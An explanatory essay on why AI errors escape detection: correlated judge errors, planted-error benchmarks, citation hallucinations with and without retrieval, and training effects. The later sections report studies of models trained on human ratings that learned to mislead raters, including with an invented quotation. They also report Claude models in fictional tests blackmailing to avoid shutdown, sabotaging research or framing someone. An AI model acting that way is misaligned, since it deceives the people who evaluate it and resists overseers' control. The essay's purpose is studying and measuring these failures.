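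Suppose model A repeats a wrong answer on 100 questions. Model B gets 70 of these right and 30 wrong. On 18 of the 30, B gives the same wrong answer as A, and on 10 of those it does so every time. The models agree on 60% of their shared failures, but only 10% of A's errors are self-consistent errors for both. Someone who compares one answer from each model would find a disagreement on 82 of the 100 questions and miss the errors on the other 18. If B improves, it will get fewer questions wrong, but its remaining errors may be more like A's.

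Shared mistakes cause a further problem when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B judge written answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Qwen2.5 7B got 41% right and Llama got 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues point out that a judge will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so it tends to overrate models weaker than itself.

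Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation r between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated judges are worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For nine judges this gives 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would be expected less than once if they were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

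Some of these errors are debatable, because the right answer was the one most of 100 people chose, and a third of the items were the ones people disagreed on most. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, reports a similar result. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from another developer helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model. The SynthAVE panel outperformed each of its members, whereas Kohli's best single judge roughly matched or beat the whole panel.

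### Errors that vary more on hard tasks

If large models made mostly self-consistent errors, asking them repeatedly would become steadily less useful. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found evidence against this for difficult tasks. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 when all the error is bias, as when a model always picks the same wrong option, and 1 when all the error is variance.

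The share of errors that varied across repeated attempts was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer, in tests of general knowledge, science and programming. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, this share fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The result on easy questions fits Tan and colleagues' findings, which came from trivia and science questions that mostly need little reasoning. On the hardest questions, larger models still made many errors that varied, which repetition can catch.

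Repetition can also reduce error directly if a program averages the answers. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. Suppose an error of 0.30 consists of 0.10 from bias and 0.20 from variance. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.02 and the total error to 0.12, which raises bias's share of the error from a third to 83%. This selective removal of variance makes the answers better. Averaging is much less practical for agents, because actions such as sending a payment can't be repeated and averaged.

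The paper drew sharp criticism for concluding that advanced AI is more likely to fail through accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the share of a model's error due to variance reveals little about the amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as over 99.9% incoherent, although it hardly ever fails. RobertM also considered the results on size mixed at best, since error-incoherence in Gemma 3 models fell with size on four of five groups of questions. In a reply, the paper's team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, answered that having a model whose few errors were nearly all random would be "a much better position to be in".

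*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the link between long reasoning and varied answers. To control for difficulty, the researchers had split the answers to each question into those with shorter and those with longer reasoning. The longer ones varied more, although both groups were about equally accurate. The critique suggests that the questions may be the cause, since a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can be made to support almost any of them. This weakens the claim that reasoning makes models erratic, but it matters less for detection, because a program that asks each question several times will detect the variation whatever its cause.

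*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) points out that measuring bias requires the right answers, which a benchmark has but a hospital or bank usually lacks. Without them, a model whose answers have drifted away from the facts can still look consistent. Kinne has a commercial interest in this argument, having founded a company with its own method for detecting such drift, but self-consistent errors are a clear example of the problem.

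### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

The radiotherapy clinic estimated its missed errors by repeating the same chart checks. Two checkers can make a similar estimate by comparing the lists of errors they found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many in the next catch are marked. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the method's use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects found by each inspector as a catch.

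Suppose one checker finds 30 errors in a document, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second checker found 18 of the first one's 30 errors, or 60%. If that is also its catch rate for errors in general, then its 24 errors are 60% of the total:

estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the checkers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so an estimated 4 remain unseen. A common correction for small numbers adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives an estimated total of 39.8 errors.

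As with repeated checks, the estimate is too low if some errors are easy for both checkers and others are hard for both, which is often true of two language models. Suppose the document contains 60 errors, and the first checker catches 30 of them and the second catches 24, or 40%. If they worked independently, the second would catch 40% of the first one's 30 errors, which is 12, and the estimate would be 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. But if both are good at catching the same kinds of error, the overlap might be 18, and the estimate would be 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. The two checkers would have found 36 errors between them, so the team would expect 4 unseen errors when there are 24.

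Errors that neither checker can find have no effect on the estimate. If both models learned the same false fact, they could miss it a hundred times without changing any of the three counts.

False alarms push the estimate up instead. If each checker in the example also reported 10 errors that weren't real, and no false alarm appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 40 × 34 / 18, or about 76. Ecologists have the same problem when a misread genetic sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again. The estimate is also too high when checkers specialize in different errors, because their lists overlap too little.

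AI reviewers' shared blind spots can make an estimate of the total number of errors too low, while their false alarms can make it too high. These biases may partly cancel out, but nobody can rely on that. A team could first remove the false alarms by hand and then, if its reviewers tend to find the same errors, treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Errors planted in research papers

Planting errors is the most reliable way to measure how many a checker misses, just as airports test screeners with pictures of guns. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) did this with machine learning papers accepted at a major conference. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote passages so that each altered paper contained an error that undermined one of its main claims. The resulting benchmark has 713 errors. Human reviewers checked a sample of 118 and judged 110 valid.

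Five models then read the papers and could each mark up to ten suspicious passages. GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors, and the others found between 19.8% and 35.2%. When only the top-ranked passage counted, no model found more than 9%.

The scores are low partly by design. The researchers discarded an error if the model that wrote it considered it too easy or could find it. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors survived this filter, compared with 39% of Gemini's. GPT-5 later found 31% of its own errors that were included in the final benchmark. Some of its earlier misses may therefore have been due to chance, although the final scoring was also more lenient.

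More recent tests with newer models have found higher detection rates. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 caught 71. Litvak reports that the best system in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which covers 74 papers from eight fields, found 71.6% of errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test on astrophysics and machine learning papers, the strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the open-weight models found fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. The human baseline is low. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 522 human reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors.

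These tests differ too much to show how far models have improved since FLAWS. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 each, while FLAWS allowed ten comments per paper. An editor would have to read seven comments for each planted error caught, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were correct.

In Litvak's tests, using different models found more errors than rerunning the same one. Three runs of the same model turned up no additional errors, although Litvak did not try different temperatures. Combining the general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google raised the number of errors found from 71 to 91, and adding two commercial review services raised it to 93.

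But the systems' misses were far from independent. The best system from each of the five providers missed 29%, 40%, 58%, 43% and 70% of the errors. If those misses had been unrelated, all five systems would have missed about 2 errors out of 100. In fact, every system in the study missed the same 7 errors.

All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper instead of changing it. One deleted passage stated that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they had selected only the results that worked, but no system flagged this. Both hospital teams also overlooked omissions when they listed the ways antibiotic treatment could fail.

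Litvak considered estimating the true number of each type of error by dividing the number found by the catch rate, so that each error found of a type caught 10% of the time would count as ten. This fails when the catch rate is zero. A better option may be to give the checker a list of what a paper should contain. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested an assessor built on the older model GPT-4o that went through a fixed set of requirements. It caught 86% to 91% of the flaws in altered text but only 45% of the omissions. When it missed an omission, it marked the requirement "unknown" instead of approving it, so a person would still know where to look.

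## Retrieval and citations

A model that learned a false fact in training will keep repeating it, and a second model may have learned the same one. An obvious remedy is to let the model look the fact up. All the major AI companies now offer this, usually through web search, and the answers come with links or references. A reader can quickly discover that a reference does not exist, but can find some other errors only by reading the source.

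### Looking up an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and gives them to the language model along with the question. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the standard version as a fixed sequence in which the program searches once and the model then writes its answer. The search program typically turns the question and each document into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides when to search, what to search for and whether to search again.

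*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of legal research tools, gives the example of a user asking for the year of the *Brown v. Board of Education* decision. A model without retrieval relies on what it learned in training, which may be very little for a more obscure case, while a model with retrieval can copy the year from the case record.

A tool can fail to find the right source or fail to interpret it correctly. When Magesh and colleagues asked one tool to define the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. In other answers, the tool found the right case but misread it. Both failures can produce an answer that links to a real document.

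### Four kinds of citation error

Citation errors differ in how much work it takes to catch them.

| Error | What a reader has to do |
|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Search for the title or open the link |
| The source exists, but the reference has wrong details | Compare the reference with the publisher's record |
| The source does not support the claim | Find and read the relevant passage |
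| The source supports the claim but is wrong or outdated | Look for later or better sources |

Wrong details in a citation are often harmless because a reader can usually still find the paper from its title. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), when models cite real works, they get the title right most often and the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, least often.

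*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) gives an example of an unsupported claim. A model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of test questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and cited the SimpleQA paper. The reference was correct in every detail, but the paper requires questions to have answers that do not change over time.

A careful reader can miss that a source is outdated. When asked about abortion law, one legal tool cited a real case that no court had overturned. But its answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an older decision that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool also displayed a positive symbol beside the citation. A lawyer who opened the link, read the passage and looked at the symbol could have found nothing wrong.

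Checking that a reference exists takes much less effort than checking that it supports a claim. A program can look up a reference in databases in about a second. Two postgraduate students who checked just over 120 claims against research papers for Fan and colleagues needed around ten hours. If the only check is a reader who clicks on links without reading the pages, an unsupported claim should get a detection rating (D) of 10.

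### Legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Both added AI tools with retrieval in 2023 and early 2024, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested three of the tools between March and May 2024. They registered their 202 questions in advance so that they could not choose them based on the results. Of these, 80 were general legal questions, 70 were about law that varies between courts or has changed, 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise.

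The researchers called an answer incorrect if it contained a false statement. They called it misgrounded if it was right but cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer saying that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct, but it is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted both kinds as hallucinations, and counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

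The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers. All figures are approximate.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI, but only because it gave so few complete answers. A refusal is at least easy to detect, and the lawyer knows to look elsewhere. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to include a false statement.

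Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary of the study, suggests that misgrounded answers may be worse than invented cases. Misgrounded answers are certainly harder to detect, but they describe the law correctly by definition, so a false statement that cites a real case is probably more dangerous. Westlaw's tool produced several such statements. In one answer, it wrote that the Supreme Court had established a rule about fraudulent loans in *Robers v. United States*, when the court had held the opposite. In another, it presented a defendant's announcement as the court's own view.

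Poor searches contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, and reasoning errors contributed to 28%. For Westlaw's tool, the figures were 20% and 61%, so it more often retrieved relevant documents but misread them.

A design choice in Westlaw's AI tool may have made some errors harder for lawyers to spot. Westlaw puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on some point. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw the tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out flagged cases. If so, leaving out the citation converts a visible error into a hidden one, because the lawyer never sees the red flag.

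All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. They differ from GPT-4 in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show which errors retrieval removed. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates may not apply to everyday legal work.

These products have since changed, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions. LLRX also reports that a federal appeals court in *U.S. v. Farris* (April 2026) found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. Newer legal tools can therefore still contribute to errors in court filings, though one case isn't enough to estimate how often.

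### The same models with and without web search

Fan and colleagues compared the same models with and without web search, which is a better test of what retrieval changes. Their benchmark asks open-ended questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. For questions outside programming, an automatic judge takes up to five claims from each answer, looks for the cited sources and reads them in full where it can.

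The table shows the results for research questions, without search and then with it. The middle row is the difference between the other two.

| Share of claims | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source missing or details wrong | 28.1% → 6.4% | 38.6% → 7.0% |
| Reference correct, but claim unsupported | 47% → 46% | 45% → 23% |
| Any of these failures | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |

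With GPT-5.2 Thinking, search seems to have removed mainly the bad references. Most of them disappeared, while unsupported claims with correct references stayed about as common as before, so their share of all failures rose from 63% to 88%. With Opus, search also halved these harder-to-detect errors, but their share still rose from 54% to 76%.

A reader who looks up every reference but never reads the sources would catch the errors in the first row and miss those in the second. With search, this reader would miss about as many errors per claim from GPT-5.2 Thinking as without it, and half as many from Opus as without it. The number of undetected errors did not rise for either model.

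GPT-5.2 Thinking may still have attached real but unsuitable papers to some claims that previously had invented references. The totals would not show this if it also corrected about as many other claims.

The difference between the two models may partly reflect what they cited. Claude used more encyclopedias, while GPT found more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open. A model that finds only a paper's title and summary can write a correct reference but still has to guess at the details.

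Search helped less with legal questions, most of which Fan and colleagues took from the study by Magesh and colleagues. With search, the share of faulty claims fell from 44.8% to 33.0% for Opus but rose from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. That small increase may not be real, because the judge's decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched people's only 87.9% of the time. The benchmark is also meant to be hard. Half of its research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

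### When the retrieved text does not contain the answer

Sometimes a search returns text on the right subject that does not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al.) found that when the retrieved text was inadequate, models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. If a model would have said it didn't know without the text, retrieval has replaced an obvious failure with one that is harder to detect.

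Magesh and colleagues saw an extreme case when they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge had decided, probably because the search matched Wilgarten's first name with the plaintiff's surname. The link worked, so anyone who checked only whether the case existed would have missed the error.

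Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern when models answered from memory. They asked short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but little-known. The models abstained more often on the invented items and guessed more often on the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has seen traces of a real item in training, which makes a guess worthwhile. Partly relevant search results might encourage guessing in the same way.

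### Counting false references

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic references in four fields. The models had no retrieval, and the set did not include the largest models of the time. A program compared 69,557 references with three databases and scored each from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched the most similar record. The title counted for 60% of the score, and the authors and the year for 20% each.

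Naser counted a reference as real only if it scored at least 80. By this rule, 41.7% of all references were false, with rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But most references that scored between 65 and 79, which Naser calls "probable real", were genuine papers. Another model looked up 75 of these on the web and confirmed 71.

| Naser's category | Score | Share of references counted as false |
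|---|---|---|
| Probable real | 65–79 | 58.3% |
| Near miss: resembles a real title | 50–64 | 31% |
| Distant chimera: loosely resembles real work | 30–49 | 4.7% |
| Outright invention | Below 30 | 6.0% |

If the "probable real" references count as real, the overall share of false references drops from 41.7% to 17.4%. About 2.5% of all references are outright inventions.

Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references instead of inventing new ones. The scores can't fully establish this, because an invented paper with an ordinary title may resemble a real one by chance. Either way, a false reference that resembles a real paper is probably harder to catch than one that doesn't, because a reader who searches for the title will find the similar paper and may assume it is the one cited.

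Many of these errors behave like guesses, so asking again helps detect them. References that a model gave in only one of three attempts were real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice.

An audit can also create false references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws an earlier finding that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers were untraceable. The audit program had extracted the references from PDF files, where a lost space can break an identifier and a piece of a table can look like a reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) accounts for such errors by counting only the increase in unmatched citations over the level before language models existed.

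Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, audited systems that could search the web. They tried to open each web address the systems cited and looked for the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had no copy, they counted the address as invented, although some may have been real pages that were never archived. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses were dead and 3% to 13% were apparently invented.

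Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Most of this difference came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which had a rate of 13.3%, while OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%. The Gemini agent averaged 113 links per report, about 15 of which would have been invented.

These errors are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests links and let them correct their answers. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked it.

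A model that has to replace a dead link may choose a working page that does not support its claim. The link checker, which would have caught the dead link, can't detect this new error. Rao and colleagues tested only whether the pages existed, so their results don't show how often this happened.

### Checking a claim against its source

Some programs compare each claim with its source. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) used a language model to check 6,921 claims in answers that another program had already flagged as suspicious. Human annotators had marked 1,206 of the claims as unsupported. The model caught 1,035 of these and missed 171, or 14%. It also flagged 1,549 other claims, so 60% of its flags were false alarms.

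That catch rate is good compared with that of a reader who never opens the source. The false alarms matter more when a program acts on the flags. Mulakkayala and colleagues tried deleting the flagged claims, replacing them with text from the source, or having a model rewrite them. AI judges found the fewest faulty answers after deletion, but deletion also removed more than a third of the text.

One answer gave the date of a woman's arrest, which was not in the source, and the prison sentence she faced, which was. Deletion removed both, so the reader is missing a correct fact and has no sign that anything is gone. In another case, the program replaced an unsupported sentence about a restaurant's atmosphere with one from the source about its menu. The new sentence would pass a check against the source, even though it is about something else.

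### Errors that vary with the wording

Retrieval can also make errors easier to detect. *Rethinking Hallucinations* tested 16 older models, the newest from the Llama 3 family, on multiple-choice questions. It varied the prompt for each question and called an answer consistent if two randomly chosen versions led to the same answer at least 80% of the time. With ten versions, one can lead to a different answer from the rest, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

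The retrieval test used two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, with each question paraphrased ten ways. A simple search program found Wikipedia text by matching words. Retrieval reduced errors overall, as many questions were now answered correctly and consistently. Many errors that had been consistent now varied with the wording, while a smaller share of questions changed from varying errors to consistent ones.

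On one question, Llama 3 8B nearly always chose a sentence stating that a bar owner had retired in 1992. With retrieval, some paraphrases of the question brought up a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model changed its answer. Other paraphrases did not retrieve it, and the model stayed with 1992. The chance that two paraphrases gave the same answer fell from 82% to 45%.

The search program seems to have caused much of this variation. On one set of questions, paraphrasing changed the retrieved documents for about 70% to 75% of the questions whose answers varied, but for less than 30% of those whose answers were consistently correct. On the other set, it changed the documents for at least 80% of questions in every group, so the contrast was much weaker.

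Asking a question several times can reveal an error that varies between answers, but not one that stays the same. Retrieval reduced the number of errors and made some of the remaining ones easier to catch with this check. This result goes against the idea that safety measures leave behind the errors that are hardest to detect.

However, the check has to reword the question each time. If it repeats the question word for word, a keyword search will return the same document, and the model may well repeat its mistake. Rewording also causes false alarms. In another example, a model that had consistently chosen the right answer began giving different answers because some paraphrases retrieved unrelated documents.

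The effect may differ in current systems. A choice from a list is easier to score than a written answer with citations, but most people don't use chatbots that way. Newer models also write their own search queries, which could reduce differences in users' wording or add new ones.

### Measured and inferred shifts

Fan and colleagues tested the same models with and without search, so they directly measured both the fall in bad references and the growing share of unsupported claims. *Rethinking Hallucinations* also reports a direct comparison, which found a shift from consistent to varying errors.

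Comparisons between the other studies are less reliable. Naser found many distorted references from models without retrieval, and Rao and colleagues found a smaller share of invented web addresses from models with search. But the two studies used different models and questions, and matching a reference to a database is a different test from checking that a link works. Magesh and colleagues showed that legal tools misread real cases, but did not show that the same tools would have invented cases without retrieval.

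None of these studies counts errors from outdated sources before and after adding retrieval. Retrieval could reduce such errors by finding recent documents, or add to them by finding an old document that contradicts what the model correctly learned in training.

To measure conversion, researchers would have to follow individual claims. They could collect claims with invented references, let the same model search for replacements, and have someone read the new sources. Retrieval would have fixed the errors if most of the new sources supported the claims, but would only have made them harder to find if the sources were real papers about something else.

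## Safety training and human approval

A reader who sees that a cited paper exists may approve a claim without opening the paper. If a company trains its model on that approval, the training rewards a real but unsuitable reference as much as a suitable one. Companies do train models on people's ratings, and they also train them against specific kinds of misbehaviour found in tests. Both kinds of training can improve a model, but they may mainly remove the faults that people were looking for.

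### What a rating rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. Asking a person about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers, 60% of answers with a subtle mistake and 10% of answers with an obvious one (these numbers are invented). Replacing an obviously wrong answer with a right one raises the model's chance of approval by 80 percentage points, and replacing it with a subtly wrong one raises it by 50, so training encourages both changes. Training favors the right answer when the model can find it, but on a question that is too hard for the model, the only way to raise the chance of approval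 is to make a more convincing mistake.

### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real raters. They trained two small models of about 7 billion parameters each. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge it, during which they could run it and write their own tests.

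The percentages in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
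| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly changed how often the models were right, but raters accepted 50% to 62% more wrong answers after it. A rater choosing at random between the two options would accept half of the wrong answers, so the raters of the passage questions did worse than chance after the training. They had done only slightly better than chance before it, probably because the passages were too long to read in three minutes.

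Before the training, a model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and raters noticed. Afterwards, it argued for wrong answers more consistently. In one case, it invented a quotation full of economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the rater agreed with the answer because of the statistics.

Before the training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after it, some passed all three to five of the rater's tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% and was better organized, which made its mistake easy to find.

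The wrong answers had become harder to recognize, which makes this a case of conversion. The raters were at least as attentive as before, even though supervising reliable machines may make people less so. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model and 540 on each from the earlier one.

### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training setup explain much of the result. The training program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer having enough text to answer them. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they repeated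 the training, their models ended up choosing option A almost every time or option B almost every time.

Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full text to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed around 50%. This agrees with the invented ratings above, since the model learned to answer correctly once it had the information it needed. They retested only one of the three settings. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on their users' feedback.

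Wen's team defended the missing information as realistic for human evaluation. That is partly fair, because people often rate an answer without seeing all the evidence. But a developer would normally make sure the model itself could read the passage it was answering questions about.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors people would have accepted. Combining the two experiments gives a rough estimate. A model with 49% accuracy gives 51 wrong answers per 100 questions, and raters who accept 46.7% of them accept about 24. A model with 72% accuracy gives 28 wrong answers, and raters who accept 70.2% of them accept about 20. Training could therefore make the remaining errors much more convincing and still reduce the number that people accept.

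### Plausible answers instead of non-answers

Early language models often gave no usable answer. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text. It sorted the outputs into right answers, wrong answers and non-answers, which included refusals and text that could not be read as an answer.

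Models that were larger or had extra training to follow instructions gave more correct answers and far fewer non-answers. Plausible wrong answers replaced many of the non-answers, which almost disappeared with GPT-4. For example, one geography question asks for the largest city within 98 km of Altea. A user will check a map if the reply is unrelated text, but may not if it names a real city.

Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models came in two versions, one with the extra training and one without. The versions with the extra training gave far fewer non-answers and far more wrong answers, so quiet errors rose in both number and share. The BLOOM models' extra training consisted of example tasks, not human ratings, so training to please raters cannot be the whole explanation. Any training that consists mostly of questions with answers may teach a model to answer every question.

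Zhou and colleagues also asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge the models' outputs. These judges often accepted wrong answers, even to questions that people could recognize as difficult. Such mistakes were rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is simple. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and none used tools or reasoned at length before answering.

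### Tests that reward guessing

Models have improved since then but still guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame this partly on how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know.

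A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected value of a guess is

p − L × (1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). Without a penalty, every guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 points, the threshold rises to 75%.

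The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on 4,326 short factual questions. The model answered each question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The table shows each model's results without and with the remedy, calculated from the published scores.

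| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The remedy removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It did the reverse of conversion by turning wrong answers that looked fine into visible non-answers. Most of the remaining errors were ones the model had made twice.

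Every model also lost some right answers, so a developer who compared only accuracy would reject the remedy. When the researchers added the scoring rule to each question, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. Without it, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering. But as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users seldom say how serious a mistake would be.

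### Training on cases like the test

When a test reveals a specific kind of misbehaviour, developers can train the model on similar cases. The model will probably then score better on that test, but the test may become a worse guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this by testing Claude Sonnet 4 on three kinds of fictional dilemma. In one, the model learns that a company is about to shut it down and gets a chance to blackmail the person responsible. The others tempt it to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model seriously misbehaved 22% of the time across the three tests.

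The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI did not give in to temptation. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, even though every example showed the right behaviour. When the AI in the examples also explained its values and why it was refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered the rate to about 1%.

Another set of examples was much less like the tests. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas similar to the tests. The advice examples also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call training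 on similar dilemmas risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

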